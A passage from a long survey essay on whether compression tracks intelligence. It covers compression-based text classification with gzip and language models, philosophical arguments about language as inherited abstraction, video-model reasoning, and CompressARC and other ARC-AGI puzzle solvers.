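Opitz notes that word overlap can count as a lossy compressor, because it reduces a text to a set of words. The distance of 0.8 in the example can also be written as 2 − (10 + 8)/15, where the "compressed size" of a text is its number of distinct words. This gives the compression claim some support, but the set discards word order, grammar and repetition, and the distance works no worse without them. Gzip probably also gets most of its accuracy on these datasets from shared words, and matching words takes little understanding.

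An older study, *Textual case-based reasoning for spam filtering* (Delany and Bridge, 2006), found the opposite. Replacing a spam filter's hand-built features with a distance based on compression made the filter more accurate, though much slower. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, cite this as evidence that compression can beat distances based on word counts. The two results are compatible, because spam is an unusual kind of text. Spammers often disguise words by changing a letter or two, so a program that counts words treats them as new, while gzip can still match the remaining letters. This may explain the difference, but the choice of hand-built features may matter just as much.

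### Stronger file compressors

The spam study also compared two compressors, gzip and PPM. PPM, a statistical method that predicts each character from the ones just before it, usually makes text much smaller than gzip does. The filter was about equally accurate with either one.

Jiang and colleagues compared four compressors on three datasets and found a moderate correlation of 0.6 between compression ratio and accuracy. Differences between the datasets could produce this correlation even if the choice of compressor made no difference, so it may not support the compression claim. Texts in the Chinese news dataset are long and repetitive, so every compressor shrinks them a lot, and they are also relatively easy to classify. English news items are short, hard to compress and harder to classify.

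Within a single dataset the pattern was different. Bzip2 compressed the English news to 2.57 bits per character and gzip only to 3.38, yet bzip2 was the worst classifier of the four. Jiang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect that bzip2 loses information about character order when it rearranges the text before compressing it.

A cleaner test is to keep the same program and raise its compression effort. Hurwitz and colleagues did this in their 2026 survey with zstandard, a newer relative of gzip with adjustable effort levels. Raising the level from 3 to 15 improved accuracy in 82 of 110 set-ups, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. So better compression helps a little when nothing else changes. Other choices, such as how to combine two files, can matter far more. In the survey's tests on pictures of handwritten digits, joining two files end to end gave 27% accuracy, while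 adding the pictures together pixel by pixel gave 85%.

### Language models as compressors

File compressors differ only moderately in strength, whereas language models compress text several times better than gzip. Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) used this larger gap for a much more demanding test in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*. They combined RWKV, a 169-million-parameter language model, with arithmetic coding and put the resulting code lengths into the ordinary NCD formula.

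The test used three datasets. AG News has four categories of news, and DBpedia has 14 categories of encyclopaedia entries. The third dataset was the atheism and computer graphics groups from 20News, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. The classifier received 5, 10, 50 or 100 labelled texts per category and classified each test text using the three labelled texts nearest to it. Each comparison was slow, so each experiment used only 100 test texts at a time and was repeated five times with new samples.

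The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, leaving out the size of the language model.

| Compressor | AG News | 20News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 78.5 | 59.3 | 82.4 |
| zstandard | 74.3 | 59.6 | 78.5 |
| lzma | 107.0 | 68.5 | 111.5 |
| RWKV | 24.8 | 20.4 | 24.8 |
| **RWKV's accuracy compared with the file compressors** | Higher | About the same | Lower |

RWKV compressed AG News and DBpedia equally well, to less than a third the size of gzip's output, but it classified better than gzip on one dataset and worse on the other. Nobody could have predicted this from the compression rates alone.

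The result also held for GPT-2 and OPT, two other language models with roughly 120 million parameters. They compressed the texts to between 24% and 27% of their original size. Both classified better than gzip on AG News and worse on DBpedia. Because the three language models are so similar in strength, the experiment compares language models with file compressors but can't show whether a strong language model gives better distances than a weak one.

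In 2025 the same researchers published a second paper, *Large language models and normalized compression distance: Better compression yet worse accuracy*. According to their survey, it used the same nearest-neighbour method with models including GPT-2 and the newer Llama 3. The 2024 results were mixed and this subtitle is more definite, but both papers contradict the expectation that a better compressor will give a better distance.

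### Why smaller files can give worse distances

The compression rate may matter little for classification. Lzma made the short texts longer, because it adds a fixed amount of data to every file, but it classified about as well as gzip. That is because the extra data is part of both C(xy) and the size subtracted from it in the NCD formula, so it cancels out in the numerator. It makes the denominator larger, which shrinks all the distances but hardly changes their order if the texts are of similar length.

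In this invented example, each of three texts has the same compressed size when compressed alone. One of the other two is related to the first text and the other is not:

| Compressor | One text (bytes) | With related text (bytes) | With unrelated text (bytes) | NCD, related | NCD, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File compressor | 150 | 260 | 285 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, with 60 extra bytes per file | 210 | 320 | 345 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
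| Language model | 50 | 95 | 94 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The language model produces by far the smallest files but puts the unrelated text closer. Cilibrasi and Vitányi admitted that better compression could in theory make the NCD worse, and the experiments with language models suggest that this also happens in practice.

Hurwitz and colleagues think the likely cause is the way the texts are joined. Gzip searches the second text for strings that occurred in the first. A language model treats the second text as a continuation of the first, and it saves bits only if the first text makes the words of the second more probable. But its training text contained few documents in which one news item ends and another begins without warning. After a report on a football match, the model assigns a high probability to more of the same report and a low probability to the start of a new item, even if that item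 is also about football. The extra bits needed to encode the new item may hide the savings from the shared topic.

Another possible cause is that a language model can already predict the common phrases that two football reports share, so the first report helps it compress the second less than it helps gzip. The small size of the compressed files may also matter. An average AG News item has about 236 characters, which RWKV compresses to about 59 bytes, so a one-byte difference changes the distance by almost 0.02. None of these explanations easily accounts for the opposite results on AG News and DBpedia, which remain unexplained.

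The 2024 paper also compared the NCD with distances computed inside the same models. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and the distance between two such lists is a common measure of similarity. The NCD worked better than these internal distances for GPT-2 but much worse for OPT, although OPT compressed the texts slightly better than GPT-2 did. OPT therefore had useful information about which texts were similar that its code lengths did not reflect.

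### A contrary result with GPT-2

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Approximating Human-Like Few-shot Learning with GPT-based Compression*. They gave GPT-2 one text, y, as context and added up the bits it needed to encode another, x, which estimates the conditional complexity K(x|y) directly. They compared the resulting distances with gzip's NCD.

| Task | GPT-2 | gzip |
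|---|---|---|
| News topics, one example per category (% correct) | 47.8 | 30.2 |
| Medical abstracts, one example per category (% correct) | 27.9 | 25.6 |
| Bank customers' questions, 77 categories (% correct) | 34.0 | 20.3 |
| Choosing the right legal holding from five (% correct) | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| Sentence similarity, correlation with human ratings | 0.55 | 0.51 |

GPT-2 outperformed gzip in all six classification tasks and in five of six sentence-similarity tests. It was also far better at ranking search results by relevance. On a set of scientific claims, it scored 0.648 out of 1, while gzip scored 0.053.

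The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers used only the standard formula for gzip but tried three ways of normalising the distance and two ways of measuring length for GPT-2. One length measure uses the logarithm of each token's rank in the model's list of guesses instead of a code length. The rank is much like the number of guesses in Shannon's game. This measure gave the correlation of 0.55 for sentence similarity. With true code lengths, GPT-2's best correlation was 0.48, lower than gzip's.

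For news topics, however, GPT-2's advantage was real. With true code lengths and standard normalisation, it was still right 41.3% of the time, well ahead of gzip. On the medical abstracts, the same choice removed its lead. The news topics came from AG News, where Hurwitz and colleagues also found language models ahead. The two papers therefore agree on the classification dataset they share, and the later paper adds a dataset on which the advantage is reversed.

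Some of GPT-2's advantage may also come from what it learned in training rather than from how well it compresses. A search query and a relevant document may use different words for the same thing, and gzip can't connect these. Huang, Xie and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia more than twice as much as GPT-2 small did. But they ran nearly all the similarity tests with GPT-2 small, so they didn't show that the stronger compressor measures similarity better. A model trained on a billion pairs of related sentences classified 53.1% of the bank customers' questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-2.

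Research on images also gives some support to the idea that better compressors classify better. Hurwitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a neural compressor classified images more accurately than traditional compressors when few labelled examples were available. So a better compressor can give a better distance, but researchers have to check this for each kind of data.

### What the NCD adds to the compression claim

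The best evidence for the method comes from data for which people have no good list of features. In the 2026 survey, the NCD correctly classified 80.7% of a set of malicious Android programs after 1,000 labelled examples, compared with 68.3% for the best conventional method. Long sequences of machine code have no obvious equivalent of words to count, but a compressor such as gzip finds repeated strings of any length, and many of these help tell programs apart. This supports the idea that a search for short descriptions can find shared regularities without hand-chosen features.

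A compressor can find regularities in text without understanding them. Opitz also used gzip to separate positive from negative messages on Twitter. With 1,000 labelled examples of each kind, it was right 55.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. "I loved this film" and "I hated this film" share nearly all their letters, so gzip rates them as similar. A classifier trained on word counts reached 69.2%, because training can teach it that "loved" and "hated" matter more than "film". The NCD cannot learn this, which is also why it could not give authors priority over translators in the Russian novels.

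The poor classification results may be the fault of the NCD formula rather than the compressors. The NCD is guaranteed in theory to give good distances only with ideal compression, and joining two texts end to end is a crude way to find out what they share. OPT's results support this explanation, since its internal distances measured similarity much better than its code lengths did. The classification results are therefore only weak evidence against the view that good compressors are intelligent. The NCD's successes are also limited evidence for that view, because they may come from shared words or repeated strings, which even a weak compressor can find.

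## Is the structure of language doing the work?

Gzip can sort news items by topic because items on the same topic use the same words, so its success depends on how people write as well as on how well it compresses. The language objection extends this doubt to language models. On this view, compression and intelligence appear to go together mainly because researchers study both in human writing. The objection has three versions:

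- Inherited abstractions: people have already compressed the world into words, so a model that predicts text takes over their division of the world into objects, causes and intentions.
- A shared medium: researchers write their tests in language, so a model that is good with language will both compress text well and score well.
- Repeated strings: compression distances work on text because related texts repeat the same words and phrases.

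Any of these can be true without the others. For example, replacing every written test with a picture puzzle would remove the shared medium, but a model that solved the puzzles might still have learned its abstractions from text.

### Rothschild's argument

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, makes a detailed case for inherited abstractions. The chapter, which Rothschild lightly revised in May 2026, treats the development of AI as a very expensive experiment on what language adds to a mind. The argument has three steps:

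1. Language models reason across domains, meaning subjects such as number, location and the behaviour of people and animals. When Rothschild asked GPT-4 what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, its answer combined facts about tables, rolls and gravity.
2. Systems without extensive training in language do not reason across domains. Programs that play go or recognise faces can be superb at their own task. But a game-playing program needs hundreds of hours of practice at each new game, while people use their general knowledge to pick it up quickly.
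3. The best explanation is that language is compact enough to make inference tractable, which means feasible with the available computing power.

Language is unusual in being both compact and able to describe almost anything. Compactness alone is not enough, since chess notation is very compact but can only describe chess.

Rothschild compares text with video to show how compact language is. Thirty seconds of video at the quality of a very poor video call take up about 2.5 megabytes, and *War and Peace* takes up about 3. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, whereas a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million, or 60,000 times as many. The video also shows the thief's appearance and how the lock broke, but someone who only wants to know whether the bicycle is still there doesn't need those details.

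File size is only a rough guide to how hard something is to predict. An hour of video of a blank wall is easy to predict, and Rothschild accepts that predictability depends on how probable the different continuations are, not on how many there are. In one respect the comparison understates the gap between the video and the novel, because the video is already compressed and the novel isn't. Gzip would probably shrink the novel to little more than a megabyte.

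The bicycle example also shows why a model might learn more from text. Suppose that a good language model needs 25 bits to encode the sentence, and that understanding the situation saves one of them, or 4%. If the same understanding also saves one bit of the video, that is less than a ten-millionth of the video's total. Training rewards every saved bit equally, so a video model can save far more bits by predicting shadows and camera noise than by learning what a thief is.

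### Levine's question

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, the roboticist Sergey Levine (2025) asks why models that predict video have not produced the same results as models that predict text, even though video shows the world more directly. Levine answers that language models may have skipped the hard part of learning. People had to work out useful ways of representing the world from experience. A language model can copy some of these representations from what people wrote, without using whatever learning method produced them. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

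The essay's title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers at Meta and New York University use the same image and describe text as a lossy compression of reality.

Levine and Rothschild agree on a lot, but their explanations of why language helps have different consequences. If language helps because it is compact and general, then any other compact and general code should help too, including one a machine invented. But if it helps because it preserves the results of human thinking, a machine's own code would not replace it until the machine had done some comparable thinking itself.

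Levine described another difficulty with video to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointed out of a window records pedestrians, cars, water and clouds, and a model trained on that video could learn the physics of clouds and nothing about the pedestrians. Text, he said, has "already been abstracted" into what people care about.

However, Levine thinks a learner can find out what matters without words. A robot with a job can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. Someone who watches a year of assorted sports and is only then told to play tennis will have learned much less about tennis than someone who knew from the start that they would have to play it. If Levine is right, a goal can provide some of the guidance that Rothschild attributes to language. This counts against the view that compression alone is enough, because the goal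 determines which information is worth keeping.

### Video models in late 2026

Some of the facts behind these arguments have changed. In 2024, Rothschild wrote that video systems struggled to continue a video sensibly. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) then showed that Google's Veo 3 could do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as outlining objects, simulating the use of tools and solving simple mazes.

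Newer video models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, an ability that had made language models much more useful. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5. In one experiment, the model had to recolour a picture by an invented rule, which swapped the red and blue channels, inverted one and shifted the other. When the prompt only explained the rule in words, Omni usually did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. Adding a single example lowered the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts tested with still pictures, so for this task a picture evidently conveyed the rule better than words did.

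The examples helped less consistently with reasoning. On 50 visual reasoning tasks, the error fell only slightly. On some other tasks, it rose again after the first few examples because the models mixed up elements from different examples.

These results show that video prediction now yields much more than attractive videos, but they don't refute Rothschild. He specified that a refutation could come from a video system with no language-based training whose continuations showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers, or from a program that learned new games about as fast as people do. The video models don't qualify, because language was part of their training. *LaLa-World* (2026) explains that descriptions in words allow video generators to learn from the enormous amount of video on the web. *SWAM* (2026) describes robot models that start from video paired with language and predict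 both video and actions. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples, and leave the question open.

Rothschild's claim has therefore not been refuted, but it has not been severely tested either. Developers have a practical reason to include language, since users want to give instructions in words. As a result, there is no model without language of similar size to compare with the others.

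*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports an experiment that took a trained language model and trained it further on video without any text. The model's average score on text tests rose from 48.0 to 48.9. Learning to predict video may have helped a little, but the model already had the abstractions of language to build on.

There is better evidence that machines can find useful visual abstractions by themselves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites work in which visual representations learned without any language match those learned with it. Some world models, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, predict a compact internal summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Rothschild mentions V-JEPA 2 in the 2026 revision and thinks such systems deserve discussion but leave the basic argument intact. That seems right for now, because recognising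 objects and planning movements fall well short of reasoning across domains.

### One puzzle in two media

The cleanest comparison of symbols and video uses a Rubik's Cube with two squares along each edge. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to show what happens to a solved cube after a given series of turns. The camera shows only three faces, so a model has to keep track of stickers that disappear from view and return later in other places.

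One group of models generated video, while the other predicted only the colours of the 12 visible stickers. Both received the same list of turns. Computation is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| What the model predicts | Parameters | Turns | All visible stickers correct (%) | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, one step at a time | 2.8 million | 20 | 94.0 | 0.008 |
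| Colours, all steps together | 2.8 million | 20 | 99.9 | 0.0004 |
| Video | 70 million | 9 | 44.6 | about 0.1 |
| Video | 1 billion | 9 | 83.7 | 3.14 |

The best video model used roughly 400 to 8,000 times as much computation as the colour models but was less accurate. The comparison favours the video models because their scores are averages over nine turns, while the colour models' scores are for the position after the twentieth turn.

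Twelve stickers with six possible colours carry at most 31 bits. A single frame of the video has about 1.6 million bits before compression, nearly all unrelated to the puzzle's state. The experiment therefore strongly supports Rothschild's idea that a compact medium reduces the computation needed for inference. But a list of colours is not a natural language, so the benefit came from compactness, not grammar or vocabulary.

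The colour models did inherit something from people, because the researchers knew that only the stickers matter and built this into the data. When Guo and colleagues likewise trained a small video model to also predict the sticker colours and use those predictions when drawing the frames, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%, roughly matching an ordinary video model more than 25 times its size.

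### From the model to the medium

If language helps because it is compressed, then compression still matters even if the objection is right. The compression takes place in the language itself, over many generations of speakers, before any model starts training.

There is good evidence that languages are efficient codes. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" is short because the listener already has the idea of a car. People take in about a billion bits per second through their senses, while speech conveys about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages researchers measured. The colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages are close to the best possible trade-off between having few terms and being precise.

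Experiments also show such codes developing. When pairs of people repeatedly have to identify the same abstract figure, they soon shorten a long description of a person ice skating with both arms out in front to "the ice skater". In other studies, each learner in a chain passes an invented language on to the next. Its words develop reusable parts only if the language must be both easy to compress and able to express many meanings.

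Locating the compression in language does not weaken the necessity reading and may even strengthen it, since general reasoning seems to require a compact description, whoever supplies it. The sufficiency reading becomes weaker, because a language model can compress text very well without having shown that it could extract the same concepts from raw experience. Similarly, a student who learns from someone else's excellent notes may pass the same exam as the student who wrote them, but only the writer has shown an ability to pick out what matters in a long course.

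How much it matters that a system got its concepts from its training text depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is success in achieving goals, or a high average score, the source of the concepts makes no difference. If it is efficiency at acquiring new skills, the concepts in the text count as help the system received in advance.

Inherited abstractions also can't explain why systems given the same text differ. Gzip gets the same human concepts as a language model, but it can't draw even a simple conclusion from them. A model has to do a great deal of compression of its own before it can use the compression already in language. The objection is right that text gives models a head start, but it doesn't follow that their own learning is trivial.

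### Code and mathematics

Language models also do well on material that isn't ordinary language. Across models, compression correlates with test scores about as strongly for code and mathematics as for general knowledge. AI agents have proved new mathematical theorems, including the improved bound for sample compression schemes described earlier.

In people, these abilities seem to be largely separate from language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews brain scans showing that the areas that respond to words and sentences are mostly inactive when someone does mathematics, solves a problem in formal logic or reads computer code.

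This is a good reply to the view that the vocabulary and grammar of natural language are responsible for the link, but it does little to answer the claim about inherited abstractions. People designed programming languages and algebra as compact notations that make important distinctions easy to write down. Models also learn them from textbooks, comments and worked solutions, which explain in ordinary words what the symbols are for.

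### Thinking without language

Another reply is that human reasoning may partly precede language. If so, language recorded many of our abstractions without creating them. Fedorenko and colleagues draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can no longer use words or grammar but can still do arithmetic, reason logically, find their way around and work out what someone else believes.
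- Some deaf children grow up for years with almost no access to either speech or sign language. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some aspects of their reasoning develop late.
- Infants who can't yet speak, crows, elephants and octopuses all solve problems that require inference.
- Conversely, people with some genetic disorders have close to normal language but impaired reasoning, so language doesn't guarantee thought either.

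The evidence from aphasia is limited because the patients had language for years before their injury and may have used it to learn concepts they later kept. The deaf children provide a better test, though their results are more mixed. These results show that complex thought is possible without language, but the children's delays could mean that language makes some of it easier to develop.

That is close to Rothschild's own position. Rothschild accepts that language may not be necessary for any form of thought researchers have tested, and claims only that it makes some inferences much easier. Number is the best example. People seem to need a system of counting symbols to grasp exact quantities above about three, but not to see that one group is larger than another.

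Watumull's *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a rejoinder to Fedorenko and colleagues, goes further and argues that language creates thoughts rather than merely expressing them. It draws on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, so it doesn't answer the evidence that some people still reason well after losing their language.

People also need far less text than machines. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has encountered 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer than a large language model. This is probably because people have other sources of abstraction, including their senses, their actions and whatever they inherit through evolution. So the success of language models shows that text can be enough to produce general reasoning, but not that human intelligence arose in the same way.

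### Tests written in language

The shared-medium version is a problem mainly for the correlation between code length and test scores. All 12 benchmarks in the first broad study were text, and the correlation was strongest when the compressed text matched the subject of the test. We would expect this if code length and test scores both reflected command of a particular kind of writing.

Adding pictures to a test may not solve the problem. Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which models that accept both images and text often answered questions about an image without using it. If the wording of a question gives the answer away, the test still measures skill with language.

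The Rubik's Cube experiment gives some idea of what happens when researchers score pictures directly. As each video model trained, its prediction error usually fell and its accuracy rose. Between models of different sizes, however, lower error did not always mean higher accuracy. After 1.5 million training videos, the model with a billion parameters had a lower error than the one with 70 million, but it got all the visible stickers right in only 3.7% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model.

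This is much less orderly than the results for text. But the error here is a squared difference between numbers, which is only loosely related to code length. The large model was also still early in its training, and it later overtook the small one. The absence of language may not be the cause, since a video model can reduce its error a lot by drawing the cube more accurately, without putting the colours in the right places.

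### Repeated strings

People repeatedly use the same name for the same thing. Two photographs of bicycles may share no long run of bytes, but two sentences about bicycles probably both contain the word "bicycle". When gzip matches strings in text, it is therefore also crudely matching concepts, and people did the difficult part when they agreed on the word. This helps explain why counting shared words worked about as well as gzip. Genomes and malicious programs also repeat strings, so the point is not really specific to language.

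A simple test would be to take pairs of related texts and paraphrase one text in each pair so that it shares as few words as possible with the other. Gzip's distances should then become almost useless for identifying the pairs, but a language model that has learned both wordings might still need fewer bits for the second text after processing the first. If the model's distances still identified the pairs, compression would be detecting more than repeated strings.

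### An experiment to separate the versions

Each version of the objection challenges a different part of the compression claim. The objection about inherited abstractions challenges the claim that compression is sufficient for intelligence, and therefore the claim that the two are identical, because excellent compression might produce intelligence only when the data already contain the results of human thought. The objection about a shared medium challenges the claim that compression and intelligence are correlated, because the correlation might hold for skill with language but not for intelligence in general. The objection about repeated strings challenges only the support that clustering by compression gives to the sufficiency claim. None of the three is a reason to doubt that intelligence requires compression.

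Researchers could separate the first two by building a simulated world and recording the same events in three forms: descriptions written by people, video without any words, and a compact code that another network learned from the video alone. They would then train three networks of the same design, one on each form. The tests would cover several domains, such as where a ball will land, which character will help another and which box holds more objects. Each test would have a written and a wordless version, and every network would get the same brief practice with the format.

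| Which networks do well | What this would favour |
|---|---|
| Only the one trained on descriptions, in both versions of the tests | Inherited abstractions |
| Only the one trained on descriptions, and only in the written version | A shared medium |
| Those trained on descriptions and on the learned code, in both versions | Compactness, whether people or machines supply it |
| All three, after enough training | Compression in general, with language only saving computation |

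Guo and colleagues have done a small part of this, with one puzzle, one domain and a compact code they chose by hand. They plan to look next for symbolic representations that work beyond a single hand-built environment.

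## What can compression do where there is no language?

Giving a compressor problems that contain no words is one way to test the language objection. ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by shifting each object one pixel to the right. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. It gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if its size and the colour of every pixel are correct.

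Liao and Gu's program, CompressARC, attempts these puzzles with no knowledge of language and almost no data. For each puzzle, it trains a small neural network on that puzzle alone, starting from random weights.

### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Liao and Gu look for the shortest program that prints the entire puzzle, and they let the program print anything in place of the missing answer. A program that stores every known pixel separately is long. A program that generates the known grids from a common rule is much shorter, and the same rule will probably produce the right answer too. To keep the search manageable, CompressARC considers only programs that generate the grids with a neural network:

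1. The program draws a list of random numbers, z. Each number has its own mean and spread, which training can adjust.
2. The network turns z into probabilities for the colour of every pixel in every grid, including the missing one.
3. CompressARC adds up two code lengths. The first is the cost of specifying z, which is zero if the numbers follow a standard bell curve and rises as training moves them away from it. The second is the cost of correcting the known grids, log₂(1/p) bits for a pixel whose true colour had probability p. The missing grid adds nothing, because any answer is allowed.
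4. Training changes the network's weights and the distribution of z to make the total smaller.
5. After 2,000 rounds, CompressARC submits the two answers that the network has produced most often, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

In symbols, the total is

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + Σ log₂(1/p(pixel)), summed over the known pixels,

where N(μ, Σ) is the adjusted distribution of z and N(0, I) is the standard one. In an invented puzzle with 500 known pixels and ten equally likely colours, the grids take about 1,660 bits without a rule. If z can specify the rule in 60 bits, and the network then gives each correct colour a probability of 0.99, the corrections take only seven bits more.

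In one of Liao and Gu's examples, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre (red for up, blue for down and so on). After 50 rounds, the network's answers had the blue lines in the right places, and after 350, most boxes had the right colours. By the end, 14 of the 18 parts of z contained no information. The other four specified where the lines were and which colour belonged to which direction, much as a person might explain the puzzle. In some repeat runs, training also emptied one of those four parts, which can happen when pressure to save bits removes information before the network has learned to use it, and CompressARC then usually failed.

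### The score and what it cost

CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. Its network has 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. A U-Net, a standard image network, solved only 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles when trained on one puzzle at a time, but Liao and Gu marked it as failing every puzzle whose answer differed in size from the input. CompressARC won third place in the 2025 paper awards of the competition for these puzzles, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

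The score is low compared with other results. The average person solves 76.2% of the training puzzles, and a brute-force search through hand-written rules reached 40% on a private set. CompressARC is impressive because it learned so much from two or three examples. Learning that much from so little is close to what some people mean by intelligence, which they define as efficiency at acquiring new skills, but under that definition we also have to subtract what the designers built in.

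### How much did the designers build in?

Liao and Gu built several symmetries into the network. By default, recolouring a puzzle, turning it on its side or reordering its example pairs doesn't change the probability the network gives it. To treat red differently from blue, the network has to use bits of z, and breaking a larger symmetry takes more bits. Most rules are unaffected by such changes, and because the symmetries are built in, the network doesn't need to learn this from examples.

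We can't tell from the published results how much these symmetries contribute, because Liao and Gu did not test the network without them. The gap between 20% and 0.75% reflects the combined effect of the symmetries, the compression objective and the specially designed layers. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) built colour symmetry into a network from a different family of small models and trained it with only the eight flips and rotations of each puzzle. The network outperformed one earlier model and roughly matched another, both of which had needed large numbers of recoloured puzzles. Built-in symmetry can evidently replace a lot of data, but this result doesn't establish how many of CompressARC's 20 percentage points depend on it.

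The layers also contain knowledge about the puzzles. One shifts a grid by a single pixel, and another carries information across it in a straight line. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to improve this design, and they believe individual layers are responsible for individual abilities. CompressARC can crop a picture, fill in missing parts and connect dots with lines. It can't count, rotate a shape, repeat an operation many times or predict what an agent will do. So compression chose among the operations people had supplied but didn't invent the missing ones. In clustering by compression, users also supplied much of the necessary knowledge when they prepared the music files.

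CompressARC also doesn't minimise the full description length. In their online account of the method, Liao and Gu derive a total that includes the bits for the network's weights, but the program they ran leaves those out. At two bytes each, the 76,000 weights take up about 1.2 million bits, as much as 400 grids of the largest size, 30 by 30 pixels. A good code for approximate weights would be much shorter, but leaving the weights out lets the network store details of the puzzle in them without increasing the total being minimised. This seems to have happened in a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape. Halfway through training, one part of z lost most of its information while the answer stayed the same, and Liao and Gu think the network had memorised that information in its weights. They call leaving out the weights "somewhat reckless" and think including them might improve the results.

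Vakde makes a related objection in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, which is that CompressARC learns new weights for every puzzle and can't share anything between puzzles except its design. The puzzles have ideas such as symmetry and hidden objects in common, so the shortest description of the whole set would state each idea once and reuse it. Liao and Gu also thought of training on all the puzzles at once, but did not try it because it would have slowed down their experiments.

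### Small models trained on many puzzles

Later systems also used no text, but scored higher by sharing what they learned across puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on all the puzzles together, with the answers to the evaluation puzzles hidden. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the grids as pictures and trained an ordinary vision model on ARC data alone, then trained it further on each new puzzle. The model scored 60.4%, three times CompressARC's score.

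Training on many puzzles may help less than these numbers suggest. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined another small network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and found that most of its performance came from training on the same tasks it was tested on. The network scored 40.3% after training on both sets of puzzles and 31% after training on the evaluation puzzles alone. ARC Prize considers the second approach fundamentally similar to Liao and Gu's.

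Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It searches directly for short programs that reproduce a puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for common patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Searching for short descriptions therefore works in quite different kinds of system, but here too human knowledge guides the search.

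### Language models on the same puzzles

Systems that learned from text get the best scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a language model with 176 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as CompressARC. Several copies of the model write programs that might transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise the results.

| System | Learned from | Benchmark | Score (%) |
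|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 20 |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | 44 |
| Hu's vision model | ARC puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | 60.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5 |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 7 |
| AlexNot | Hand-written patterns | ARC-AGI-2 | 13.3 |
| Frieder's agents | Mostly text and code | ARC-AGI-2 | 87.2 |

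The systems attempted different sets of puzzles from each benchmark, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the last two rows is very large. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports an even higher top result of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, the system has to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one step to the next, and 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

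These results are evidence against the idea that language models are good only at language, since the tasks involve shapes, colours and unexplained games. But they don't show that compression works without language, because the winning systems had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Frieder also attributes the high score to many choices of design and training, so it can't be credited to compression alone.

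### Images and sound

Models trained on text can also compress data that contains no text. Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla, the language model they had tested on Wikipedia, small pieces of photographs and recorded speech, converted into characters it could process. Chinchilla reduced the pictures to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound.

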